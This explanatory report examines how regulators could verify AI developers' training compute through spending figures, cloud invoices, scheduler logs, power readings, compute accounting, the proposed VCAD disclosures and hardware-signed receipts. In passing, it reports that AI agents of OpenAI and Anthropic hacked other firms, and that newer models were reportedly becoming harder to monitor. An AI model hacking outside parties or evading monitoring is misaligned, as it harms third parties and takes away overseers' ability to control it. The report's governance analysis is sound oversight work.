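Only the spending totals came from OpenAI's documents, and these included projections for the last quarter of the year. Epoch AI also had to interpret a $1 billion figure for research compute that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". It assumed two years, so it put actual spending in 2024 at $2 billion. The cost of the final runs is an outside estimate. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI multiplied the size of the cluster by the length of the run and the rental price, and for most other models it started from estimates of their training compute. Errors in those estimates therefore carry over into the 7%.

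Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs took about 23% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, compared with about 10% at OpenAI. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that had published accounts for their stock market listings. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on the training cost of one video model, which could have been between $5 million and $51 million.

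These are shares of spending, and the shares of operations could be quite different. During experiments, chips often sit idle between jobs, while engineers try to keep them busy throughout a final run. If final runs took 10% of the chip time at 40% utilisation and other R&D took 90% at 20%, final runs would account for about 18% of the operations.

OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference that year, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. If the developer with 500,000 chips also used half of its chip time for R&D, and a tenth of that R&D time for final runs, all of its final runs in those 90 days would total about 8 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer with 16 times the capacity needed to cross California's threshold could therefore stay below it while allocating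 its chips in a typical way.

Anthropic has published an estimate that about 6% of its R&D compute went to safety work and 12% to R&D led by AI systems during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither figure shows how much compute went to a particular training run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes regular, audited disclosures, but its public categories would still combine training with experiments.

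### What these estimates can rule out

A lab's hardware capacity is most useful as an upper limit on its training compute. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in the year to September 2025 and, according to Denain and Wu, used only cloud services for that work. At $1.50 per chip-hour, the low end of their price range, that would have paid for 94 million hours on Nvidia H800s. Even at full 8-bit speed, the chips would have performed only 6.7 × 10^26 FLOP in total. If the accounts and the price are right, MiniMax can't have completed a run of 10^27 FLOP on that budget.

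The same accounts don't rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP. At the 16-bit speed and 30% utilisation, MiniMax could have performed almost exactly that many operations, although it would have had no money left for other R&D. Z.ai's accounts set a weaker limit because its reported figure excludes spending on hardware it owns.

To set an upper limit on one model's training compute, an analyst also has to count every site the developer could have used. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers, so a limit based on only the largest one would have been too low. Counting every site avoids this error but usually gives a limit much higher than any real run would reach.

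Satellite images can reveal a large site that nobody has announced, or show that a supposed one doesn't exist. They can also help compare the size of known sites. Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. But a training run can cross a legal threshold of 10^26 operations without a very large site. At 40% utilisation, about 32,000 H100s could perform that many operations in 90 days. They would need about 47 MW, and GB200s with the same computing capacity would need 27 MW, compared with OpenAI's 1,950 MW.

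Global sales figures are too imprecise to reveal a cluster that small. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were running if installation took three months and 12 million if it took six. That difference of 4 million is 125 times the capacity needed for the run. backslashN argues that Anthropic's disclosure is bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because developers may be able to train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor.

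Analysts who find a site and estimate its capacity correctly may still attribute it to the wrong company. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, from SpaceX, whose own lab had been using it. The building and its chips stayed where they were, so an analyst with only satellite images could not have seen that a competitor was now using them.

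## Why do hardware records count as more direct evidence, and who can obtain them?

Satellite images couldn't reveal that Anthropic had taken over Colossus 1, but SpaceX's contract and invoices would name the customer and give the dates. Anthropic's own logs would show which training runs used the chips. Developers keep such records to pay bills, divide chips between teams and restart failed runs.

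### What each record shows

In the table, a scheduler is the software that assigns jobs to chips, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model that the developer saves during training.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open | Who else may have a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler logs | Which chips each job used, and when | Utilisation; jobs on other clusters | The cloud company, if it runs the scheduler |
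| Cloud invoices | The type of chip and the hours billed | Whether the chips were training, answering users or idle | The cloud company |
| Purchase and inventory records | How many chips the developer owns, of what type and since when | What the chips did | Chipmakers, server makers and resellers |
| Power readings | When the equipment was working, and roughly how hard | The type of chip and the model it was training | The data center's operator and the electricity company |
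| Training logs | Tokens processed, speed, loss and restarts | Earlier runs and the generation of synthetic data | Usually nobody, unless another company hosts the logs |
| Checkpoints | The number of parameters | The number of tokens and chip-hours | Usually nobody, unless the developer publishes the model |

The invented run of 10,000 chips for 90 days would appear in all of these records. Its scheduler log would list 21.6 million chip-hours. If the developer had rented the chips at $1.80 an hour, its invoices would total about $39 million. The meters would record about 31 gigawatt-hours for the computing equipment, assuming 1,450 watts for each chip and its share of the server. The training log would show 26 trillion tokens, and the checkpoints would show 200 billion active parameters.

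From the invoices alone, an inspector could calculate that the chips performed at most 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the total they would reach at peak speed. The inspector could use the scheduler log to separate the training run from the developer's other jobs. With the training log and a checkpoint, the inspector could also calculate the run's compute from the model's design, which gives 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

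Cloud companies often know more about a customer's computing than their invoices show. Erben and colleagues note in their Joint Research Centre study that these companies also monitor performance and can see how a customer's chips are connected. A customer that used tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network for a long period was probably training a large model, and data on the traffic between the chips could make that judgement more precise. But these records still give only an upper limit on the compute used for training, since the customer may have used some of the chips for something else.

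Erben and colleagues also suggest checking the reported chip-hours against energy consumption. In the invented run, dividing 31 gigawatt-hours by 1,450 watts gives 21.6 million hours, which matches the scheduler log. But the same energy could have run newer GB200 chips with about 1.75 times the total computing capacity, so the inspector would also need the inventory.

Some useful records exist before training begins. In the two weeks before a large run, a developer typically has a final plan that specifies the cluster, the expected utilisation and the shortest and longest likely duration. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers notify the Commission at this stage if they expect to cross the threshold. An inspector could later compare the plan with the logs and ask about any large difference.

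### Why records are more direct

A benchmark score is indirect evidence of training compute because it also depends on the training data, the developer's methods, any distillation and the inference compute used in the test. A scheduler log directly records chip use, and none of those other factors changes how many hours the chips ran.

Both methods usually lack one important number, which is often utilisation when the hardware records are complete. If utilisation was between 30 and 50%, the typical range for large runs, the highest compute estimate is 1.7 times the lowest. With the wider range of 20 to 60% that Erben and colleagues give, the highest estimate is three times the lowest.

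Estimating compute from performance requires the developer's algorithmic efficiency relative to the reference model, which is unknown. The published rates of efficiency improvement, 3 and 60 times a year, give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 if the reference model is a year old and by a factor of 400 if it is two years old.

Utilisation also can't exceed 100%, whereas nobody knows of a comparable limit on how much training methods can improve. The 8,000 A100s in the log described earlier could perform at most 1.8 × 10^25 operations in 12 weeks. If the log is complete, the run was below California's threshold. It could still have crossed the European threshold, which the chips would reach at 55% utilisation. That would be high for a large run but possible, so the inspector would need a measured utilisation figure.

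Past training runs are also a better guide to utilisation than to the effect of better training methods. DeepSeek's V3, for example, achieved about 33% of its chips' 16-bit speed, which is within the typical range for large runs, and an inspector can reasonably expect a new run to fall in the same broad range. An analyst's correction for better training methods can be out of date within months.

Lawyers use "direct evidence" more narrowly, for evidence that proves a fact without any inference, such as eyewitness testimony, and call evidence that requires an inference circumstantial. By that definition, a log could be direct evidence that certain chips ran a certain job, but only circumstantial evidence of the total FLOP, which someone still has to calculate. Circumstantial evidence isn't necessarily weak, and US judges routinely tell juries so. Hardware records are more direct than test scores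 because the inference is shorter and another expert can check each step, but they aren't conclusive.

A record's weight as evidence also depends on when and why the company made it. US courts generally admit records that a business made as a regular part of its work, at the time of the events they describe. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a railroad's accident report did not qualify, because its main use was in litigation rather than in running the railroad. A scheduler log made during training is therefore better evidence than a summary the developer writes after a regulator asks about the run.

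A record is harder for a developer to dispute when the supplier also has a copy. The cloud company wants full payment and its customer doesn't want to pay for hours it didn't use, so both have a reason to check the invoice. A developer that later claimed the hours were wrong would have to explain why it had paid for them. This protection is weaker when the developer and the supplier belong to the same group, as at Google, which trains its models on its own chips in its own data centers. Records of any kind can also be false or incomplete.

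### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission has the most explicit legal power to obtain a developer's compute records. Article 91 of the AI Act currently allows it to request the technical documentation that the Act requires and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the possible fines.

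The required documentation includes the computational resources used for training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. It doesn't explicitly include scheduler logs or invoices, so the Commission would probably have to request those as additional information and show that it needs them. Its need would be easiest to show if the developer had reported a figure just below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If a developer has already accepted the duties that apply above the threshold, its exact total matters much less. The Commission could also ask for the assumptions behind a reported figure, since developers must document them even when their estimate is within the permitted 30% margin.

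Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer can be fined up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for ignoring a request, the same maximum as for breaking the Act's main rules. This maximum also applies to incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, even if the developer was only negligent. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower limit of 1% or €7.5 million for ignored requests, but Article 101 makes no such distinction. Christoph calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

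The power has several gaps, including an exemption for certain models released under a free and open-source licence. According to the European Commission's guidelines, their developers don't have to prepare the technical documentation unless the model is in the systemic-risk category. But that category often depends on training compute, which the documentation would help to check. This could matter for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which anyone can download and whose pretraining used only about 3% less compute than the European threshold. If its licence meets the conditions for the exemption, the Commission might have to ask for evidence that DeepSeek was never required to compile.

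Some well-known older models may also lack this documentation for now, because developers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

Article 91 also lets the Commission demand records only from the company that provides the model. The Commission can't use it to make an outside cloud company hand over its copy of the invoices, which would be the best check on the developer's copy.

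If the developer's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under the European Commission's *Article 92*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. Officials may demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, and this access can be as extensive as the developer's own employees have.

The regulation doesn't mention training records, and the infrastructure that hosts a finished model may be in a different place from the cluster that trained it. With access to the weights, officials could count the parameters, but they couldn't tell how many tokens the developer had used or how long the chips had run. Article 92 is therefore most useful for checking the parameter count, which is one of the two numbers in the architecture formula.

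The Commission can use both powers before it opens formal proceedings. It normally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, or longer if a court case suspends the period. The regulation doesn't require developers to keep their raw logs for that long, so if the Commission requests them late, only summaries might remain.

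### What US authorities can demand

State regulators have less specific powers over compute records. California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, but the law has no equivalent of Article 91 of the EU AI Act. To obtain scheduler logs, the attorney general would have to use general investigative powers or sue and request them during discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. The unredacted documents that SB 53 requires developers to keep would help little, because they don't have to include training compute.

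New York's RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Once the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, that office may be better placed than a prosecutor to ask routine questions about compute. How much it can learn will depend on the rules it adopts and on whether developers cooperate.

Federal export investigators have stronger powers, but they usually investigate who has the chips rather than how much compute went into a model. The Commerce Department can subpoena records, and its rules generally require the parties to an export to keep records of it for five years. Sales records like those the department sought in the Megaspeed case can show that a restricted chip reached a particular buyer, but not what the buyer trained on it.

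To learn that, investigators would need the job logs. A Chinese lab has little reason to provide them, and US officials have no practical way to force it to. If the lab had rented its chips from an American cloud company, investigators could subpoena that company instead.

### What cloud companies have to report

Cloud companies keep detailed records for billing, but the AI Act doesn't require them to report their customers' training runs. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, now revoked, directed the government to make cloud companies identify foreign customers who were training highly capable models and report those training runs. It also required companies to report any cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP/s.

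The cluster rule would have missed some important runs. Its limit of 10^20 FLOP/s equals about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, but about 32,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could reach California's threshold in 90 days. A regulator that relied on cluster reports would need a much lower limit to find every site where a developer could train a model of that size.

Erben and colleagues compare such customer checks to the rules that require banks to identify their customers to prevent money laundering. A regulator could use the checks to learn which companies had access to enough chips for a large training run, even if those companies had reported nothing, and could then ask them what they had trained. The recent US rule on overseas access to advanced computing also gives cloud companies more reason to identify their customers.

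The EU would need help from other governments to run such a scheme, because about 75% of data centers are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary alternative, where a developer asks its cloud company for usage data and gives it to the regulator as proof of compliance. This would suit a developer that wanted to show it was below the threshold, but one with something to hide would probably decline, which might prompt the regulator to make a formal request.

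### Has any authority asked for compute records?

No authority is publicly known to have demanded scheduler logs or invoices to check a developer's training compute. The closest examples are two export-control inquiries, neither of which aimed to determine whether a model had crossed a compute threshold. In one, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In the other, the House Select Committee on China cited internal Nvidia records that included DeepSeek's chip-hours for V3.

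According to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, the AI Office's first formal requests in August 2026 included extra questions for companies with models in the systemic-risk category. The office also expected companies to have checked whether their models met the criteria for that category. Training compute is one of the criteria, so the requests may have covered it, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described their subjects as cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

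*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that newer models were becoming harder to monitor. These questions are urgent, but knowing either company's exact training compute would not answer them.

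The AI Office may also lack the staff to check compute claims in detail. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the largest models as small, and cites a report by the nonprofit Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. Uuk summarises an open letter in which Pour Demain and other groups urged the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare, including their compute use. The groups pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on these declarations.

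Officials may also receive records without asking the developer. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has launched a tool for whistleblowers. An employee could use it to report a cluster or training run that the office didn't know about, and the office could then request the relevant logs. EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation. Erben and colleagues consider this protection useful for finding undeclared runs.

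### Objections to handing over records

Developers can object that compute records contain trade secrets, since a rival could use them to estimate how much a model cost and how efficiently it was trained. Erben and colleagues reply that hardware records are usually less sensitive than details of the model's architecture and training data. A regulator that asks only for chip types, hours and utilisation can therefore check total training compute without learning how the developer designed the model.

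EU law also limits who can see the records. When a company under investigation asks for access to the Commission's unredacted file, only named lawyers, economists and technical experts who don't work for the company may read it. They must report any job they take with the company or its competitors within three years of the investigation. These limits also protect a cloud company whose invoices are in the file. However, the Commission can disclose information it needs to prove an infringement, and it can overrule a confidentiality claim if there is a stronger interest in disclosure.

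Courts may limit how much a regulator can demand. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a 2024 German decision that required any disclosure of trade secrets in a competition investigation to be suitable, necessary and appropriate. Under a similar test, a regulator could defend a request for total chip-hours more easily than a request for every training log.

The volume of data is a more practical objection. If 100,000 chips each recorded their utilisation once a minute for 90 days, they would produce about 13 billion readings. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept totals and averages instead, such as the average number of chips in use, their utilisation and the total running time. Large developers already calculate these figures to control their spending, so reporting them should add little work. False entries would be harder to detect with less detail, but the regulator could ask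 for the raw logs from selected days.

Collecting the records in one place also creates a security risk. A thief could use them to learn where a developer's clusters are and how they are connected, and a stolen checkpoint could be a working copy of the model. The Commission's independent experts must keep what they see confidential and maintain security protocols. The European Commission's *Recital 167* calls on everyone who applies the Act to protect national security interests as well as trade secrets. Inspectors can reduce the risk further by taking fewer copies, for example by counting a checkpoint's parameters on the developer's own machines and taking away only the result.

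The hardest objection to answer is that regulators can't reach some foreign labs. The AI Act covers companies that offer models in the EU wherever they are based, and Oxford Law Blogs argues that this broad scope limits evasion. A foreign company that refuses a request could face a fine, and the Commission can restrict its model's access to the European market, as Stan reported. These threats work best against companies with paying customers in Europe, and much less well against a lab that publishes its models for free, since people who have already downloaded a model can keep using it.

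The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers are disputing the Act's scope in the AI Office's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, which began after the companies' agents hacked other firms. If the courts read the exclusion broadly, a developer could train a very large model for its own use and refuse to give the Commission any records of the run.

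## How can hardware records be checked?

A regulator that obtains a developer's records still has to decide whether to believe them. In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues distinguish two ways a developer could break the AI Act's reporting rules: it could understate the compute used in a declared training run, or it could not declare the run at all.

Detecting an undeclared run is much harder than checking a declared one. Suppose a developer hands over the scheduler log of the hypothetical run, in which 10,000 chips worked for 90 days. An inspector can test the log against invoices, meters and checkpoints, and may find that every line is true. But the developer could have trained a larger model on another cluster during the same 90 days, and the log would look the same. Good evidence about the declared run is therefore not enough to rule out an undeclared one. The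 inspector also needs to know about every chip the developer could have used and what each one did.

### Checking a declared figure

The easiest check is to compare the hardware estimate with the architecture estimate. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that the developer had broken the rules, because honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. This test is too loose to be of much use near a compute threshold. Estimates of 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP differ only fourfold but fall on opposite sides of the European threshold. For a gap of that size, the inspector would have to ask for the figures behind each estimate.

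Since a developer could falsify both estimates to match, the inspector also needs at least one figure from someone else, such as the electricity company. Suppose the developer of the invented run had reported 60 days of training instead of 90. At 1,450 watts for each chip and its share of the server, 10,000 chips would use about 21 gigawatt-hours in 60 days. If the meter showed 31 gigawatt-hours, the extra 10 would power about 7.2 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is 10^25 FLOP, equal to the European threshold.

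The developer might have an innocent explanation, such as other jobs on the same cluster. The inspector would need daily or hourly readings to test it, because an annual total for the whole site would not be detailed enough.

A cloud company can supply a similar outside figure, but its records cover only the work done on its own chips, so a regulator would have to combine the records of every cloud company the developer rents from.

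### Re-running part of the training

An inspector can also test a declared run by repeating some of it. The developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, along with the code, the settings and the order of the training text. The inspector picks an interval at random, loads the checkpoint saved at its start, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If they match, the developer did that part of the training as described.

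The two checkpoints will rarely be identical, because chips round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding slightly. The inspector therefore has to allow for small differences. The developer should also give the regulator a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint when saving it. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the whole file, so altering the file later would change the code.

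If the developer of the invented run saved a checkpoint every hour, the inspector would have 2,160 intervals to choose from. Repeating 20 of them would take less than 1% of the original compute. The chance of finding at least one false interval depends on how many there are:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − false share)^(number of intervals repeated)

If 10% of the intervals were false, 20 random repeats would give an 88% chance of finding a false one. If only 1% were false, the chance would be 18%, and 100 repeats would raise it to only 63%. Random checks are therefore likely to find widespread falsification but can easily miss a few false entries. The inspector can improve the odds by also choosing intervals that look unusual, such as one in which the loss fell much faster than in its neighbours.

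Storing the checkpoints needed to re-run parts of training is a practical obstacle. A checkpoint that can restart training takes roughly 12 bytes per parameter, so 2,160 checkpoints of a model with 200 billion parameters would fill about 5 petabytes. Reinforcement learning is also harder to repeat than pretraining, because the model generates its attempts partly at random and may use outside tools. No outside inspector is publicly known to have re-run part of a leading developer's training. Even a successful test would not provide evidence about other runs.

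### Accounting for every chip-hour

An inspector can use compute accounting to look for undeclared training runs. The developer lists all its chips and everything they did over a set period. The chip-hours used by the listed jobs, plus the idle chip-hours, should equal the number of chips multiplied by the length of the period in hours.

Take the earlier example of a developer with 500,000 H100-equivalents. Over 90 days, or 2,160 hours, it has 1,080 million chip-hours to account for. Suppose its records show the following:

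| Use | Chip-hours (millions) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 486 | 45% |
| Experiments and other research | 378 | 35% |
| Declared training runs | 54 | 5% |
| Idle or under repair | 76 | 7% |
| Unexplained | 86 | 8% |

At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation, the unexplained hours could hold a training run of this size:

(8.64 × 10^7) × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

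A gap of 8% is therefore large enough to hide a run above California's threshold. For this developer, the gap would have to be below 6.4% to rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP and below 0.64% to rule out one of 10^25. For a developer with 10,000 chips, an 8% gap over the same period could hide only about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so larger developers need more accurate records.

These limits assume that a run stays within the 90 days and uses 16-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed, a run could perform twice as many operations in the same hours. If the developer left 8% unexplained in four consecutive quarters, the total could reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

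Whether the missing hours could have supported a large training run also depends on how they are distributed. They could have if they came from 40,000 connected chips working without a break. They probably couldn't have if they were gaps of a few minutes between jobs on half a million chips, because the chips in a large run have to work together for long periods.

Even if the records have no gaps, their labels could be wrong. In this example, the chips could have done 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP of training during just the hours labeled idle. An inspector could check that label against power readings, since an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one. Hours labeled as experiments are harder to check, because a large experiment can look the same from outside as a small training run.

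It is also not always clear where one training run ends and another begins. Erben and colleagues think some developers may move to continuous training, in which they keep updating a model for months without a definite start or finish. The developer would still have to account for the total hours, but the inspector would need a rule for deciding which hours belonged to which model.

### Finding chips that aren't on the list

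Compute accounting covers only the chips on the developer's list. The accounts could balance even if the developer had 32,000 H100s at an unlisted site, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore divides the auditor's work into checking that the visible chips did what the company claims and checking that there are no hidden ones. He considers both necessary for nearly every proposal to slow AI development, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

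Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a map of known large clusters and their owners. Regulators could compile it from company announcements, mandatory reports and records of large chip sales, and use satellite images and energy data to look for unreported sites. The map is feasible partly because few companies have enough chips for the largest runs. But monitoring a company without its cooperation is intrusive, so Erben and colleagues would reserve it for high-risk companies that regulators suspect of persistent false reporting.

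Regulators can also learn about undeclared runs from employees. A large run needs engineers to build the cluster, prepare the data and deal with failures, so many people are likely to know about it. Erben and colleagues propose protecting whistleblowers at cloud companies as well as at developers, and letting them report anonymously through secure channels. But a lack of reports doesn't prove that there was no undeclared run, since employees may not know the legal definition of training compute or may be afraid to speak.

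A surprisingly strong model could also prompt an inspector to look for missing chips, though it wouldn't show where they were.

### Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen of the AI Futures Project published a detailed plan for compute accounting called Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures (VCAD). They designed it to support a slowdown in which companies would shift compute away from research that makes AI more capable. The plan would also create most of the records that an inspector needs to check training compute.

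The plan starts with a database of everything a company's chips do. Each entry would give the type of chip, the hours and the time, along with details that depend on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Additional details in the database |
|---|---|
| Research and development | The owner, the code and datasets, the jobs and AI agents it started, and any agent that started it |
| Serving customers | The customer's account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the company used the results for training |
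| Internal use of models | The user's key, the model, the number of tokens and any research jobs that the model launched |
| Monitoring for misuse or faults | The owner, the model, the number of tokens and the work it was monitoring |

The database would also include transcripts of what users and models wrote, except where the company has agreed not to keep them.

The links between jobs would be especially useful for measuring training compute, because an auditor could start from a finished model's main training job, trace the jobs that generated its data, and add up their hours. The European Commission's rules require developers to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which a log of the main job alone would not include. The auditor would still need each job's utilisation to convert hours into FLOP.

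Next, the company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and sort the work into categories, using AI and human reviewers. The most important category is capabilities research, which includes any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that they can't define this category precisely and that many cases are borderline.

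The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In an invented example, 64% of the compute goes to capabilities research, 2% to serving customers whose conversations the company also uses for training, 19% to serving other customers, 4% to safeguards and 4% to other research, while 7% is idle. The company would also publish its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

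To make mislabelling easier to spot, the report would describe a random sample of projects that the company had classified as unrelated to capabilities. A project that used twice as much compute would be twice as likely to appear. If 10% of the compute in that category were mislabelled, a sample of 30 projects would have a 96% chance of including some of it. If 2% were mislabelled, the chance would fall to 45%. A description could be misleading, so the auditor would have to compare it with the project's code and data.

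The auditor could also check the largest categories with arithmetic. If the developer with 500,000 chips used 19% of its chip-hours to serve customers, the chips could have performed 7.4 × 10^26 operations in that time at peak speed. Suppose the database listed 400 trillion tokens, all processed by a model with 200 billion active parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, that is 1.6 × 10^26 operations, or 22% of the peak. That is plausible, because generating text usually achieves lower utilisation than pretraining. With only 40 trillion tokens, the figure would be about 2%, and the auditor would want the developer to explain how the chips had been used.

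Finally, an independent auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it where false statements carry penalties. They would begin with the safety frameworks that large developers must publish under California's SB 53, then move to financial reports or a dedicated law with stronger penalties. They expect executives who could be liable for errors to check the figures more carefully.

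Dean and Larsen don't consider the basic version reliable enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have a strong incentive to cheat. They worry most about work run on other companies' chips and capabilities research recorded in the wrong category. Both could happen without deliberate deception, as staff gradually choose whichever interpretation gives the better figure. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional safeguards.

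If that means 6% of all compute, the error would be small enough to verify their example of a slowdown, in which a company cuts capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%. But it would be too large for enforcing a compute threshold. For the developer with 500,000 chips, 6% of 90 days' compute is 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, just below California's threshold and nine times the European one. For a developer with 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025, it is 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

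VCAD is still a proposal. Dean and Larsen published it quickly because they consider a slowdown urgent, and they say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

### What Anthropic has measured and what assessors can see

Anthropic has tried part of this accounting on itself. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) sets out three things for an AI company to track: how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

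EconoTimes reported that a large developer used 6% of its research compute for safety work and 12% for AI-driven research. These figures suggest that such a developer can already sort its computing by purpose, which is a central part of VCAD. However, they are the company's own estimates and cover only July 13 to 20, 2026. An inspector would also need the total chip-hours to learn how large a run any category could contain.

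Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company to monitor measurements like these. They would have about the same access to its systems and data as its own risk assessment teams. If those teams can see the underlying logs, the evaluators might be able to check a published percentage against them. Finding chips that Anthropic hadn't recorded would be harder, because the evaluators would be working from the company's own systems. They would also need records from its suppliers.

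The first results show that assessors may learn more than they can publish. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR, the nonprofit AI evaluator that did the study, could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Details of training compute could easily fit that description.

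METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether its own findings depended on the redacted information. An assessor with similar rights could confirm that a model was below a compute threshold without publishing the exact figure, though readers would have to trust the assessor's judgement. But METR's study was about the pace of research, and no outside assessor is publicly known to have recalculated a model's training compute from a company's logs.

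### Signed receipts from the chips

Ordinary logs come from software that the developer controls. Some researchers want the hardware itself to produce the records, so that an inspector wouldn't have to trust the developer's software.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor. This processor would monitor everything that entered or left the chip and produce a statement about the work, signed with a private key, a secret number stored inside the case. Anyone with the matching public key could check that the statement came from that device and that nobody had changed it.

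The devices in a cluster could combine their receipts into a single claim, such as that a model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The inspector could verify the claim without learning the exact total or anything about the model's design. The devices could also show that nobody had ever used them to train a model above a certain size. If someone tried to open a device's case, the device would erase its private key and could no longer produce valid receipts. Its owner could also choose a version that would permanently disable the chip.

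Receipts would make the record of a declared run much harder to falsify. They could also make compute accounting more precise, because an inspector would notice if a known device failed to provide receipts for some of its hours. They wouldn't reveal an undeclared run on chips without the device, which today is essentially all chips. To find such a run, inspectors would still need a complete list of chips, including older ones. Petrie and colleagues also propose securing and monitoring the supply chain for the cases and second processors, so that all parties could trust the devices.

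The system exists only as a design. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they list several unsolved technical problems and expect early versions to be less secure. The case would have to withstand attacks by governments, and rival states would have to trust the same hardware. Chipmakers already sell some of the components, such as processors that encrypt data while working on it and can prove which software they are running, though in April 2025 the versions for AI chips didn't support jobs that used several chips at once.

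Other designs are at a similarly early stage. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* presents a first high-level design for parties that don't trust each other, so that others can criticize it before anyone tests it in a laboratory. Cryptographers are also working on zero-knowledge proofs that could let a developer prove a statement about a training run without revealing the data or the model, but nobody has a version practical for the largest runs.

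Opinions differ on how soon inspectors could use such methods. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified now or in the near future. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. David isn't an expert and invites corrections, but the conclusion matches what the designers say about their own proposals.

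How hardware records can be checked depends largely on how far the parties trust each other. An auditor allowed into a company's offices can start with ordinary logs and invoices. Rival governments may not accept each other's logs or let foreign inspectors read them. David therefore thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably require countries to shut down data centers and rely on inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed off. Better verification tools would let the data centers reopen for permitted work.

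## When is capability evidence enough, and when is a compute figure needed?

Lawmakers chose training compute largely as a stand-in for capability, so inferring compute from capability can look circular. An official who has tested a model already knows something about what it can do, and converting the test scores into a compute figure to judge the model's capability only adds error.

Capability evidence is enough when an official wants to know how dangerous a model is, but not when a rule depends on how much compute was used to train it. Suppose a new model does as well as a well-known older one on tests of hacking skill. An official can use that result directly to decide whether the developer needs stronger safeguards. But the official can't use it to decide whether the developer broke a reporting duty that starts at 10^26 FLOP, because the developer may have matched the older model with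 far fewer operations.

### Judging danger

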